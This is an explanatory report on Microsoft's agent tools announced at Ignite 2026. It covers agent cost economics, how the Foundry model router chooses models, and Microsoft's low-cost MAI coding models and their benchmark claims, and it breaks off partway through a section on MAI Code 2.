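# Microsoft's Ignite 2026 agent tools: model routing, sandboxes, central governance and continuous improvement

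## Agents, models and what they cost to run

Microsoft Ignite is an annual conference for Microsoft's business customers and their IT staff. The 2026 conference opened in San Francisco on 17 November with a keynote by Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Judson Althoff, who heads the commercial business (Yeung, *Microsoft Ignite 2026 Keynote*, 2026). About 20,000 people attended the year before, according to *Microsoft Ignite 2025* (Patience, Ashley and colleagues, 2025).

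Much of the 2026 programme concerned agents. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to work toward a goal over many steps, calling tools such as search, code or databases. Microsoft released seven models of its own on the opening day and announced or extended four tools for companies that run agents. The model router picks a model for each request. Sandboxes are environments that limit the files, networks and credentials an agent's tools can reach. Governance controls are central settings and records that show which agents exist and limit what they may access and spend. The continuous-improvement loop uses traces, which record the request, tool calls and answer from each agent run, to help developers turn recurring failures into fixes they can test.

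Smith (2026), in *At Ignite, Microsoft Makes the Case for “Good Enough” Coding Models*, interpreted the new coding model, routing, sandboxes and governance together as a shift toward "managing AI coding as enterprise infrastructure". Whether that interpretation is right depends a good deal on costs, which depend on how agents work.

### Why one task takes dozens of model calls

A simple chatbot runs its model once per question, while an agent runs its model in a loop. The program sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools, and the model returns either a final answer or an instruction to use a tool. If the model returns an instruction, the program carries it out, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer.

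*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) measured this loop in daily use. It covers about 4,300 sessions with two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, from 43 developers over roughly eight months. A request took 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls on average. Half of the requests needed at most one further call after the first, while one in ten needed 20 or more and one in a hundred needed at least 86. The sessions came from the researchers' own work, so a bank or an insurer might see a different spread.

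The length of an agent's run depends on how the agent works as well as on the task. *FlowPlan* (Sepidband, Shin and colleagues, 2026) followed Claude Code as it fixed a bug in Ansible, an open-source automation tool. The agent found the right file on its second call. It then explored related tests and supporting files, made its first edit at call 29, and spent another 21 calls testing and rechecking the patch. The repair took 50 calls and 2.7 million tokens (a token is a piece of text, often part of a word). With a method that made the agent plan the change on a diagram of the function and check the edit against that plan, the same repair took 17 calls and about 0.5 million tokens.

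*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split of work across 500 software problems. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 used 30% of their rounds to explore the code, 34% to fix it and 17% to validate the fix. Setup and closing checks took about a tenth each.

Many of these calls look routine. *TwinRouterBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a file lookup, for which a cheap model may be enough, followed by writing the patch, which may need the strongest model available. The paper also warns that a poor choice of model at one step may not cause a failure until several steps later.

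Paul and Nandy (2026), in *AgentRouter*, tried to count the routine steps. They ran each step of an agent's work on four tiers of model and noted the cheapest tier whose output came within 2% of the top tier's quality. In their test set, only 14.2% of steps needed the top tier, and the smallest models were good enough for 35.3%. The share needing the top tier ranged from 8.7% in document analysis to 26.3% in code generation. These results are better evidence that many steps don't need the top tier than they are for any exact ratio, because the tasks had 4 to 12 steps and the top model was GPT-4o, which is far behind the best models of late 2026.

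### Tokens and prices

Model use is billed by the token. GitHub's *How model pricing works* distinguishes three types: input tokens, which the customer sends to the model; output tokens, which the model generates; and cached tokens, which the model reuses or stores. Prices are per million tokens, and each model has its own rates.

A model reads a whole prompt in one parallel pass, then writes its answer one token at a time, running in full again for each token, as *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) explains. Output therefore costs more than input. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) derives a threefold difference in cost from the hardware for prompts of moderate length. On GitHub's price list of late November 2026, output costs five times as much as input for many models.

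Most of the cost of running an agent nevertheless comes from input, because every call resends the accumulated conversation. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues studied, the median call carried about 119,000 tokens of history, 875 new tokens of input and 214 tokens of output. Providers reduce the cost with a prompt cache, which stores the processing of text a model has already read and makes rereading it roughly ten times cheaper. Even with that discount, history accounted for 59.5% of the estimated cost and output for 11.2%. The average request cost $1.01 and the median request $0.33.

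The choice of model affects these figures most. Frontier models, the most capable available at a given time, are usually also the most expensive. GitHub charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's leading public model. Two small models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, each cost one-eightieth as much, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens.

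Part of that gap comes from the hardware each model needs. A model consists of numerical weights, which the server must fetch from memory and calculate with for every new token, so a model with more weights uses more hardware. The rest comes from vendors' commercial decisions. For example, the price of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was due to double on 1 December 2026, when a promotion ended, with no change to the model.

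List prices also depend on the length of the conversation. Above 100,000 input tokens, Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times its basic rate, while Fable 5.2 has no surcharge. The median call in Zhu and colleagues' data is longer than that, and at that length Fable would cost 16 times as much as Haiku instead of 80 times. For cached text, it would cost only four times as much.

A task-specific model is built or tuned for one kind of work, such as coding or transcription. It is usually cheaper to run than a frontier model, but some general models are cheap too, such as the small GPT-6 Luna. A company can therefore cut its bill by sending easy calls to a smaller general model, without assembling several task-specific models.

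### A 40-call task at invented prices

Suppose an agent needs 40 model calls to finish a task, and 30 of them are routine. A frontier model costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, and a small model costs a tenth as much (all prices are invented). Each call sends 18,000 tokens and returns 400. A frontier call then costs 10 cents, 9 for input and 1 for output, and a small-model call costs 1 cent.

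| Arrangement | Frontier calls | Small-model calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every call goes to the frontier model | 40 × $0.10 = $4.00 | none | $4.00 |
| The 30 routine calls go to the small model | 10 × $0.10 = $1.00 | 30 × $0.01 = $0.30 | $1.30 |

The second arrangement saves $2.70, or 67.5%. The ten hard calls account for $1.00 of the remaining $1.30, so an even cheaper small model would help little. At one-eightieth of the frontier price, it would cut the total only to about $1.04. Moving five more calls to the small model at its original price would cut the total to $0.85. Once the price gap is wide, the share of calls that can safely move matters more than the small model's exact price.

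The saving depends on the small model doing each routine job properly the first time. If its mistakes forced the agent into 27 extra frontier calls, the saving would be gone. The example also treats all calls as equal, but real calls get longer as the history grows. In one set of runs, Sepidband and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the tokens went on work after the first substantial edit, mostly rereading and testing. Moving a routine call to the small model therefore saves more late in a task than early on. However, switching models can mean paying to process the conversation again, because one model cannot use the history stored in another's prompt cache.

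The cost of the same task also varies between runs. Bai and colleagues ran each agent four times on the same problem and found that the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, so a saving measured on a single run may be partly luck.

A few dollars per task adds up because many developers run agents all day. *ACEM* (2026), a paper on estimating the cost of software work by agents, cites a Gartner forecast in which nearly a quarter of surveyed technology leaders already spend $200 to $500 per developer per month on tokens for AI coding, and about 6% spend more than $2,000.

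### Who makes what

Microsoft AI, the company's in-house model group, builds the MAI models. Yeung noted that most of its releases before Ignite were specialised for work such as transcription, image generation and coding. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) presents the November releases mainly as a way to keep agents running while "token spend skyrockets".

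Microsoft Foundry is the cloud platform on which customers choose models and build, run and monitor agents. *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* (Dotson, 2026) says organisations use it to connect agents to their own data, test them and deploy them. Its catalogue holds more than 11,000 models, according to Microsoft's *From model choice to your durable advantage* (2026), and its suppliers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral. The model router is part of Foundry. Microsoft also sells Agent 365, a central system for controlling agents across Microsoft 365, its Azure cloud and Foundry.

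GitHub Copilot is the coding product from GitHub, the Microsoft-owned service where developers store and share code. GitHub lists Copilot models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Moonshot AI as well as Microsoft's own, so a developer may use Copilot without using an MAI model.

Anthropic's models became available in Foundry in November 2025, just before that year's Ignite. Directions on Microsoft (2025) reported that Microsoft committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and that Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. Microsoft sells both the frontier models and the cheaper ones it recommends for everyday work, so outside measurements, where they exist, deserve more weight than its own comparisons.

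### Generally available and preview

Microsoft attaches a release status to each feature. "Generally available" means that customers can use the feature in production with Microsoft's support. "Preview" means that they can try it without full guarantees and it may still change. Public previews are open to customers generally, while private and limited previews are open only to some.

*What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) lists much of what Microsoft announced at Ignite as being in preview. Insights, which finds recurring problems in traces, is generally available, but the new functions of the optimizer that proposes fixes are in preview. The main additions to central governance in Foundry, including the cost controls, are also in preview. Controls on outbound network traffic from agents that Foundry hosts are generally available.

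The same model can have a different release status in different products. Microsoft invited developers to try the coding model MAI-Code-2-Flash on GitHub immediately, but offered it in Foundry only through a limited-access preview. Brady lists the router's automatic mode as a preview, yet Microsoft has turned on automatic model selection by default in supported Foundry projects, so a team may rely on a preview feature without having switched it on.

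## 2025 to August 2026: the model router before Ignite

Microsoft first offered the model router as a preview in May 2025, according to its release notes. The router chose among four OpenAI models: GPT-4.1, two smaller versions of it, and o4-mini, a reasoning model that works through a problem before answering. A second preview in August 2025 added four models from the GPT-5 family.

The router became generally available on 18 November 2025, during that year's Ignite. Ten more models brought the pool to 18, which for the first time included models from developers other than OpenAI, namely Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta and xAI. *Foundry Models at Ignite 2025* (Arenas, 2025) announced the routing modes and model subsets as part of the same release. However, routing to Claude, DeepSeek, Grok and Llama models, and to OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, was still in preview in June 2026.

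By then the pool had grown to 28 general chat and reasoning models of different sizes, none of them from Microsoft AI. The router therefore helped customers mix expensive and cheap general models, but did not yet manage task-specific ones.

### How the router chooses

Customers deployed the router like any other Foundry model. The application sent every request to one address and got the answer back in the usual format, with a field naming the model that wrote it. Auto, in preview from November 2026, removes the deployment step.

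*Architecting Cost-Aware LLM Workloads with Model Router in Microsoft Foundry* (syarlagadda, 2026), written for Microsoft under a username, lists the drawbacks of other ways companies could divide work among models. Hand-written routing rules need constant adjustment as models change. Asking a large language model to choose adds another call that can fail. Separate deployments for each use split quotas and cost reports.

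The router's work on a request has three steps, as Microsoft describes them in its article on the mechanism:

1. The router reads the request. This includes the system message (the developer's standing instructions), the user's message, the definitions of the available tools and the conversation so far. In a long conversation, the latest user message usually tells it the most.
2. It estimates how well each model in the pool would answer this prompt, and applies the routing mode that the customer has set.
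3. It forwards the prompt to the chosen model, which writes the answer.

The router chooses a model before the answer is generated, so it can base its choice only on the request. If the chosen model answers badly, the application has to detect it. In an agent, the router chooses again for each model call.

Microsoft trained the router on hundreds of thousands of examples, including question answering, code generation, mathematics, summaries, conversations and agent tasks. It reports that benchmarks confirmed the savings on material both similar to and different from the training examples. Its article gives no benchmark figures, so customers can't tell from it how often the router's estimates are right.

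Microsoft also describes the router inconsistently. The main documentation calls it a "trained language model", an older version calls it a "deployable AI chat model", and the article on the mechanism calls it a lightweight machine-learning model that is "not an LLM itself". These descriptions may be compatible, since a language model need not be large, and "chat model" may refer only to how an application calls the router. The delay the router adds matters more in practice. Microsoft calls it a negligible fraction of the time the answer takes, again without giving a number.

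### The three routing modes

The routing mode determines how much predicted quality the router may give up to save money. Let q(m) be the predicted quality of model m for the prompt, c(m) its cost, and Q the highest predicted quality in the pool. For a band b, the router keeps every model for which

q(m) ≥ (1 − b) × Q

and chooses the one with the lowest c(m). Microsoft's own wording is "most cost-effective", which among models of nearly equal quality amounts to the cheapest.

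Microsoft's documentation gives example bands of 1% to 2% for balanced mode, which is the default, and 5% to 6% for cost mode. Quality mode ignores cost and picks the model with the highest predicted quality, so its band is effectively zero.

In an invented example, the router predicts a quality of 0.90 for model A, 0.89 for model B and 0.86 for model C, and the request would cost 10 units with A, 3 with B and 1 with C.

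| Mode | Band | Lowest acceptable quality | Models that qualify | Choice | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0% | 0.900 | A | A | 10 |
| Balanced | 2% | 0.882 | A, B | B | 3 |
| Cost | 5% | 0.855 | A, B, C | C | 1 |

A small change in the band can greatly affect the cost of a request. With a 1% band, also within Microsoft's example range, the threshold in balanced mode would be 0.891. Model B would fall just below it, so the request would cost 10 units instead of 3. In cost mode, however, a 6% band would lead to the same choice as a 5% band.

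The band limits only the predicted loss of quality, so the real loss may be larger. If model B's true quality on this prompt were 0.80, balanced mode would still choose it, because the router relies on its estimate of 0.89. Paul and Nandy applied their 2% threshold to finished outputs, whereas the router predicts quality before any output exists.

Syarlagadda recommends quality mode for regulated outputs and complex reasoning, and cost mode for high-volume classification, drafting and low-stakes chat. A mode applies to a whole deployment, so a company that wants both needs two deployments. A mode change can take up to five minutes to take effect.

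Microsoft offered little evidence of the benefits at launch. Arenas wrote that in early customer deployments the router could halve latency (the wait for an answer) and improve quality by up to 15%. In the same announcement, Gustavo Azambuja, an AI architect at the consulting firm Perficient, reported that waits had fallen from 10–20 seconds to 3–5. Microsoft did not name the models these customers had used before, so a switch to any smaller, faster model might have produced part of the gain.

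### Model subsets and failover

A customer can restrict the router to a list of models, called a model subset. Microsoft recommends using the subset to enforce compliance. The security team approves certain models, the developers put those in the subset, and the router sends prompts only to those. Models that Microsoft later adds to the pool stay out of the subset until the customer adds them.

The subset also affects cost. Leaving out the most expensive models puts a ceiling on the price of a call. A short list makes it more likely that consecutive calls in a conversation reach the same model and can use its prompt cache. (In November 2026 Microsoft added session affinity, a preview function that can keep a conversation on its current model for this reason.)

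If a model is temporarily unavailable, the router sends the request to the next most suitable one. This failover is on by default. It follows the routing mode and uses only models in the subset, so a subset needs at least two models for failover to work. Microsoft advises against single-model subsets, where the customer pays for the router even though every request goes to the same model.

The customer must also deploy Claude models separately in the same Foundry account before the router can use them. A model subset that includes a Claude model without such a deployment produces an error.

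### Limits known by August 2026

The router's most awkward limit for agents is on the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The router guarantees only the window of the smallest model in its pool. A longer request succeeds only if the router happens to send it to a model with a large enough window. If the guaranteed window were 100,000 tokens, the median call in Zhu and colleagues' data, at about 119,000, would exceed it. A customer can avoid the problem by limiting the pool to models with large windows or by shortening the prompt.

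The router also chooses a model based only on text, as Microsoft reminded developers in May 2026. It accepts images and passes them to the chosen model, but they don't affect the choice. The router may therefore treat a one-line question about a dense engineering drawing as an easy request. It doesn't accept audio.

Some settings work only with some models. Developers often lower the "temperature", which controls how random an answer is, to get more uniform results. Syarlagadda notes that when the router picks one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models, it ignores this setting and several others, including the one that determines where a model stops. A setting can therefore apply to one request but not to the next.

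Rate limits were a further constraint. In April 2026 the default limit for the main deployment type was 250 requests and 250,000 tokens per minute. By June the lowest tier allowed 1,000 requests and a million tokens per minute, shared by everyone using the deployment. A million tokens is enough for about eight calls of the length Zhu and colleagues found.

Microsoft charges for the input tokens the router processes, in addition to the chosen model's price, according to InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28*. Syarlagadda's formula for total cost includes only the underlying models' charges, so a team that relied on it would overstate its savings.

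The earlier 40-call task used 720,000 input tokens. At a hypothetical fee of $0.25 per million tokens, the router would add 18 cents and reduce the saving from $2.70 to $2.52. That reduction is tolerable, but the fee is proportionally larger for small-model calls, raising the cost of each from 1 cent to 1.45 cents.

### The August 2026 update

Until August 2026 the router ran in two Azure regions, East US 2 and Sweden Central. That month Microsoft extended it to 28 regions for Global Standard deployments, which may process requests anywhere in Azure's network, and to 21 regions for Data Zone Standard deployments, which keep processing within a zone such as the United States or the European Union. The regions Microsoft later listed include Australia East, Brazil South and France Central.

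More regions made the router practical for companies that must keep data within certain borders. InfoQ noted that the announcement does not explain what happens when a model in the pool isn't available inside the customer's data zone. The documentation partly answers this by stating that the router considers only eligible models and respects zone boundaries. A customer in a data zone may therefore have a smaller pool than the full list.

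Microsoft changed the pool at the same time. It added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and three OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, which form three tiers of capability and price. Brady's September roundup lists five models that Microsoft removed because it had retired them: Claude Opus 4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and the chat versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3. InfoQ leaves out Claude Opus 4.1. That model was available only to customers who had deployed it themselves, as is Claude Opus 4.8, so customers without Claude deployments gained three models and lost four.

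In April, agents that used the tools of Foundry Agent Service, Microsoft's system for building and running agents, could reach only OpenAI models through the router. From August, the update also let them reach eligible Anthropic and open-source models that were compatible with those tools.

Microsoft's *Model router updates* presented all this as "hill climbing", the company's term for progress through steady, measured steps. The AI Wire's machine-drafted summary, *Microsoft expands Foundry model router to additional regions and refreshes model pool* (2026), lists the uses Microsoft suggested. A team can compare two configurations on the same work, run the router on typical traffic to learn which requests are simple and which need stronger models, or leave the router in production to choose from the pool as the pool changes.

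### A stable interface and stable behaviour

Sanjeev Jagtap, who announced the update for Microsoft, considered automatic delivery its most important feature. The router's address stays the same when Microsoft updates the pool of models, so customers don't need to redeploy anything.

A team that has written a model's name into its code must find a replacement, change the code and test it before that model retires, and must do so for each application. An application that uses the router keeps working and can use better models as they appear. Wiggers (2026), in *Don't Build Around Today's Model. Build for the AI Control Plane*, argues that a fixed choice quickly becomes outdated when the leading models change monthly, and that companies should treat the model as a replaceable part. Avoiding the router doesn't guarantee stability either. Soto Valero (2026), in *Your Model Is a Dependency*, warns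 that any hosted model can change its behaviour under the same name and will disappear on a published schedule.

Christos Panagiotidis, a cloud engineer quoted by InfoQ, objected that "API stability and behavioral stability are different things." The router's API, the interface through which other programs call it, can stay the same while a new model behind it writes in a different style, picks different tools, refuses different requests or uses more tokens. For example, an insurer's agent might read claims and return a short structured record. The record may have the same fields after an update, but the new model may mark more claims for human review.

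Under this routing rule, adding a new model can change the customer's bill. Suppose Microsoft adds to the earlier example a stronger model with a predicted quality of 0.93 and a cost of 12. In balanced mode, the 2% threshold rises from 0.882 to about 0.911, so models A and B no longer qualify and the cost of the request rises from 3 to 12. In cost mode, the threshold rises to about 0.884, which excludes model C and raises the cost from 1 to 3. The customer should get a better answer in both cases, but has not asked to pay more for it. A new cheap model with good predicted quality would lower the cost.

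Staying on one router version did not guarantee a fixed set of models. In April 2026 Microsoft's documentation said that each router version had a fixed set, but it listed GPT-5.2, a model dated December 2025, under the router version dated 18 November 2025. By June Microsoft had rewritten the passage to say that the current version gets new models under the same version number and that only the two older versions are frozen. A team on the current version would therefore have received the August changes even if it had turned off automatic version updates to keep its pool constant.

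A subset keeps new models out, but it cannot preserve access to retired ones. InfoQ says the announcement didn't mention this way to avoid new models, and expects that most teams will not have changed the setting. But InfoQ goes too far in concluding that teams with a subset don't receive the change, since retirements still affect them. Brady tells customers to check their subsets for the removed names, and adds that older router versions don't preserve access to retired models either. A team whose subset contained only gpt-5-chat and one other model would have been left with one model and no failover.

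Microsoft and its critic differ more over the router's default than over how teams should respond to a pool change. Brady advises running a fixed set of representative requests after each change and comparing quality, latency and cost, even if the application's code is the same. Panagiotidis wants teams to treat a refresh like any other software update by recording which model answered each evaluated request, comparing the results with the previous period, and being ready to restrict the pool. Microsoft's general guidance on model upgrades is stricter than the router's default, recommending manual upgrades with explicit certification for high-risk and regulated applications. A team using the router for such an application would need to know that the default works differently and at least restrict the router to a subset of models.

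InfoQ found no accuracy figures in the announcement, no comparison of costs with a single model and no figure for the delay that routing adds. Microsoft had published evaluation tools earlier in the year and told customers to benchmark the router before sending it production traffic, so customers have to find out for themselves whether it saves money on their own work.

The router may not suit some work. Wiggers, who also covered the update for InfoQ, prefers a fixed model version where behaviour must be reproducible, as in regulated decisions, because a silent change to the router's pool of models invalidates a team's tests until the team repeats them. Microsoft recommends using the router for general traffic and deploying particular models directly for specialised or compliance-bound work. For a narrow task that an agent performs many times, Wiggers thinks one well-tuned small model is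 simpler than a router that the team also has to monitor.

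## June to November 2026: Microsoft's low-cost models

Microsoft AI spent much of 2026 building small models tuned for particular products, an approach close to what Wiggers recommends for narrow, repetitive tasks. It released seven models on 2 June at Build, Microsoft's developer conference, and seven more on 17 November at Ignite. According to the Agile Brand Guide's *Microsoft Expands Its In-House AI Model Lineup at Ignite* (2026), Microsoft pitched the second group mainly on cost per task.

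Microsoft AI's *Optimizing the frontier*, published in July, gives the reasoning behind the low-cost models. It argues that most tasks don't need a frontier general model, and that a company that tunes a model for one product can match or exceed frontier performance on that product while spending far less on tokens. Almost all the measurements behind that claim are Microsoft's own.

### The seven models from Build

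The first of the June models was MAI-Thinking-1, a general reasoning model offered in Foundry as a private preview. Microsoft also released two image models (MAI-Image-2.5 and a faster "flash" variant), two voice models (MAI-Voice-2 and its flash variant), a transcription model covering 43 languages, and the coding model MAI-Code-1-Flash. Microsoft (2026) reported that its image models ranked third for text-to-image and second for image-to-image work on Arena, an outside leaderboard based on users' votes.

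MAI-Code-1-Flash is the most important of these models because Microsoft developed its later coding and security models from it. Enterprise DNA (2026) says it has 5 billion parameters (numerical weights), while Microsoft's *MAI-Code-1-Flash model card* (2026) lists 137 billion.

Both figures are right, because the model has a mixture-of-experts design. Its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them, so about 5 billion of the 137 billion parameters are active for any one token. The number of active parameters largely determines how much computation each token needs, and the total determines how much memory the model takes up.

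### Training inside Copilot

Microsoft trained the model in the harness that Copilot uses in production. A harness is the program around a model that assembles its prompts, gives it access to tools and carries out its tool calls. Training therefore included the file-editing and terminal tools that the model would later use.

Microsoft trained the model from March to May 2026, starting from a partly trained version of MAI-Thinking-1. It first fine-tuned that version on a small set of examples so that it would follow instructions and formats reliably. It then trained the model on about 2 million synthetic agent tasks, moving from simpler to more complex ones. Finally, it used reinforcement learning across more than 150,000 environments, where the model attempted tasks and training strengthened the behaviour that succeeded. The training also taught the model to keep its work short on simple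 requests and to reason longer on hard ones.

Microsoft compared the result with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, on four coding benchmarks. The pass rate is the share of tasks a model completes correctly.

| Benchmark | MAI-Code-1-Flash: pass rate | Tokens per task | Claude Haiku 4.5: pass rate | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 71.6% | 10,800 | 66.6% | 27,300 |
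| SWE-Bench Pro | 51.2% | 28,000 | 35.2% | 29,800 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 65.5% | 15,300 | 62.7% | 17,200 |
| Terminal Bench 2 | 54.8% | 21,600 | 41.6% | 25,000 |

Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) advertised "up to 60% fewer tokens" on harder problems. That figure comes from SWE-Bench Verified alone. On SWE-Bench Pro, where MAI-Code-1-Flash and the model it was compared with both failed more often, the saving was only 6%.

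Both models ran in Copilot's harness, but only Microsoft's model had been trained in it. The test is fair for someone choosing a model in Copilot, but less useful for predicting how the two would compare in another company's agent. Haiku 4.5's results also changed between Microsoft's reports. In August, Microsoft reported that Haiku 4.5 had a pass rate of 69.8% on SWE-Bench Verified, using 20,900 tokens, which cuts the June model's lead from 5 points to 1.8.

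The model first reached individual Copilot users in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. It became generally available to business customers on 26 June, according to GitHub's *MAI-Code-1-Flash for Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise* (2026). In July, *github-copilot* (2026), from the price tracker modelcompare.dev, listed it at $0.75 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. Haiku 4.5 costs $1 and $5, so the discount per token was modest.

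### The July report on real use

Xu (2026), in *MAI-Code-1-Flash*, reported for the VS Code team on how the model performed with real developers. The first part of the report covers people who selected a model themselves in VS Code's chat between 2 June and 24 July. It uses five measures:

- code survival: the share of AI-written code still there after ten minutes of active editing
- commit survival: the share still there when the developer commits the code, that is, saves it to the project's history
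- accept rate: the share of suggestions the developer accepts
- tokens per turn: the median number of tokens the model generates for one request
- turns per commit: the median number of exchanges before a commit

The report gives only differences from MAI-Code-1-Flash, without the underlying rates.

| Measure | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 Mini | GPT-5.6 Luna | Kimi K2.7 Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
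| Code survival | −2% | −3% | +3% | +4% |
| Commit survival | −8% | −8% | +3% | +6% |
| Accept rate | −10% | −7% | +4% | −6% |
| Tokens per turn | −10% | +7% | +67% | +94% |
| Turns per commit | +28% | +17% | +17% | +11% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives a rough estimate of the tokens generated per commit. By this estimate, Haiku generated about 15% more than Microsoft's model, GPT-5.4 Mini 25% more, GPT-5.6 Luna 95% more and Kimi 115% more. But generated tokens accounted for only about a tenth of the cost in Zhu and colleagues' sessions, so the total bills could differ by much less.

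Developers may choose different models for different kinds of work. If they kept Luna for hard problems, it would need more tokens and turns for that reason alone. Xu's team therefore ran a second test through Auto, the Copilot feature that picks a model for the user.

Developers who got Haiku 4.5 were 11% less likely to return within two days than those who got MAI-Code-1-Flash, and 37% less likely to return within four. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the differences were 6% and 13%. Haiku 4.5 also used 11% more tokens than MAI-Code-1-Flash, and GPT-5.4 Mini used 13% more.

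This second test is better evidence that the model itself made the difference, but it left out Luna and Kimi, the two models whose code had survived more often. It measured whether people came back and gave no figures for code quality. The data support Microsoft's claim that its model compared well with two small rivals on simple work, but they don't show whether it was better value than Luna.

### August: version 1.1

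MAI-Code-1.1-Flash followed on 11 August. It accepts images as well as text and has 138 billion parameters, 5 billion of them active. GitHub (2026) announced a list price 73% below the first version's, and charges $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. It charges the same for GPT-5.6 Luna.

The clearest gain was in command-line work, which Microsoft had chosen to improve after feedback from developers. The pass rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 51.7% to 62.9%, just ahead of GPT-5.4 mini's 60.7%. The pass rate on SWE-Bench Verified rose by only one point, to 72.6%.

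Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash* (2026) also claims that the new version uses 25% fewer tokens to complete a task in Copilot, and that code survival rose by 4% and return visits by 9%. Microsoft's *MAI-Code-1.1-Flash model card* (2026) shows about 20% fewer tokens per task on SWE-Bench Verified but about 20% more on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so the new version's better results on command-line tasks seem to come partly from using more tokens.

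The card's results on image tasks are also mixed. On Microsoft's internal test of building a web app from a screenshot, the model scored 42.1%, against 10.0% for Haiku 4.5. On Vision2Web, which Microsoft does not label "internal", Haiku scored 13.7% and the model 11.5%.

### How Copilot picks a model

A Copilot user can choose a model or leave the choice to Auto. According to GitHub's *Getting more from each token*, Auto chooses based on the current state of each model and an estimate of what the task requires. Each model's state includes its availability, load, speed, error rate and cost. A routing model called HyDRA estimates how much reasoning the task needs, how complex the code is, how hard the debugging will be and how many tools the work will involve. Auto then looks for a model that is capable enough and ready to respond.

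Like Foundry's model router, Auto chooses a model before any answer is generated, so a wrong estimate of a task's difficulty can send a hard task to a weak model.

Project HydraFusion, which GitHub introduced in September, can correct such a mistake during the task. It plans the whole task and may use one model or several. For example, one model might draft a change, another review it and a third revise it. If the simple route doesn't produce good enough work, HydraFusion moves the request to a stronger model. Mitchell (2026) reported in *GitHub launches HydraFusion preview for Copilot coding* that users on all Copilot plans could try it from the command line by turning on an experimental setting.

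GitHub's *Project HydraFusion* states that in controlled offline evaluations its selective workflows matched or exceeded Claude Opus 5 at a lower estimated cost. "Offline" means that GitHub ran prepared tasks, without developers waiting for results or changing their minds partway. The comparison also predates Opus 5.5, which costs a fifth less per token than Opus 5, at $4 and $20 per million. On 17 November GitHub announced wider availability, more models and new benchmarks for "GitHub Copilot Fusion", apparently the same project under a new name.

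### Local or cloud

In October Microsoft announced that Copilot would be able to run models on the user's own computer as well as in the cloud. *Bringing local models and sandboxed tools to Windows and GitHub Copilot* (Jaloza, 2026) outlined a plan for Copilot to choose between the two automatically, depending on the task. Microsoft called this the next step for HydraFusion and planned experimental access in the Copilot app, the command-line tool and VS Code by the end of October.

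The local model is MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. Copilot can give it eligible coding work and use the cloud for tasks that need more capability. Memory is the other constraint, because 138 billion parameters would fill 276 gigabytes at 16 bits each, a common format. Microsoft used quantization to compress the model to about 3 bits per parameter, which reduces the weights to roughly 52 gigabytes.

Even so, Microsoft recommends a machine with more than 120 gigabytes of memory, presumably to leave room for long conversations and the developer's other programs. Few laptops have that much. In its announcement, Microsoft says the intended hardware is a class of Windows PCs with Nvidia's RTX Spark chip, such as the Surface Laptop Ultra.

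Microsoft AI reports that the compressed model keeps its full 256,000-token context window and performs comparably to the original on SWE-Bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1, but gives no scores for the compressed model. It also does not report how well Copilot divides work between the device and the cloud.

Developers pay nothing for model use when calls run locally, but they save little because the cloud version is already cheap. At GitHub's prices for this model, the median call in Zhu and colleagues' data would cost about 0.28 cents if all its history came from the cache. At that rate, a developer would save less than $3 per thousand local calls, so it would take a long time to recover the cost of a more expensive computer.

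### The seven models from Ignite

The November models cover coding, security, images, speech and automated decisions. The list below draws on Microsoft AI's announcement, its product menu and gen-ai.news' *Microsoft launches seven MAI models at Ignite 2026* (2026).

| Model | Purpose | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 2 | Complex coding, such as deep debugging and changes across many files | Generally available in Copilot on paid plans |
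| MAI Code 2 Flash | Frequent routine coding, such as explanations and small fixes | Generally available in Copilot on all plans; limited-access preview in Foundry |
| MAI Cyber 2 Flash | Finding software vulnerabilities and recommending fixes | Due in Microsoft's security products from mid-December |
| MAI Image 2.7 | Generating images from text | Announced as released on 17 November |
| MAI Realtime 1 | Spoken conversation, with speech as both input and output | Announced as released on 17 November |
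| MAI Transcribe 2 | Turning audio into text | Announced as released on 17 November |
| Decision 1.1 | Choosing among defined options inside software | Generally available in Foundry |

The total is seven only if the decision model counts as an MAI model. gen-ai.news calls it "MAI Decision 1.1", but Dotson calls it Decision-1.1 and describes it separately from the MAI family.

Business customers get the new coding models more easily than they got the first one. In June, an administrator had to turn on MAI-Code-1-Flash. Under the default settings that GitHub (2026) described in November, new models are on unless an administrator has turned them off.

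### MAI Code 2

Microsoft AI claims that MAI Code 2 reaches 96% of the performance of Claude Opus 5.5 "for just 5% of the price", and 98% of the quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price. Both price comparisons use the average cost per task.

The performance figures are averages over four coding benchmarks, which Microsoft ran in Copilot's command-line tool without subagents (helper agents that take on parts of a task). *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review* (Aleinikov, 2026) adds that the models ran at maximum reasoning effort and gives the individual scores for MAI Code 2 and Opus 5.5.

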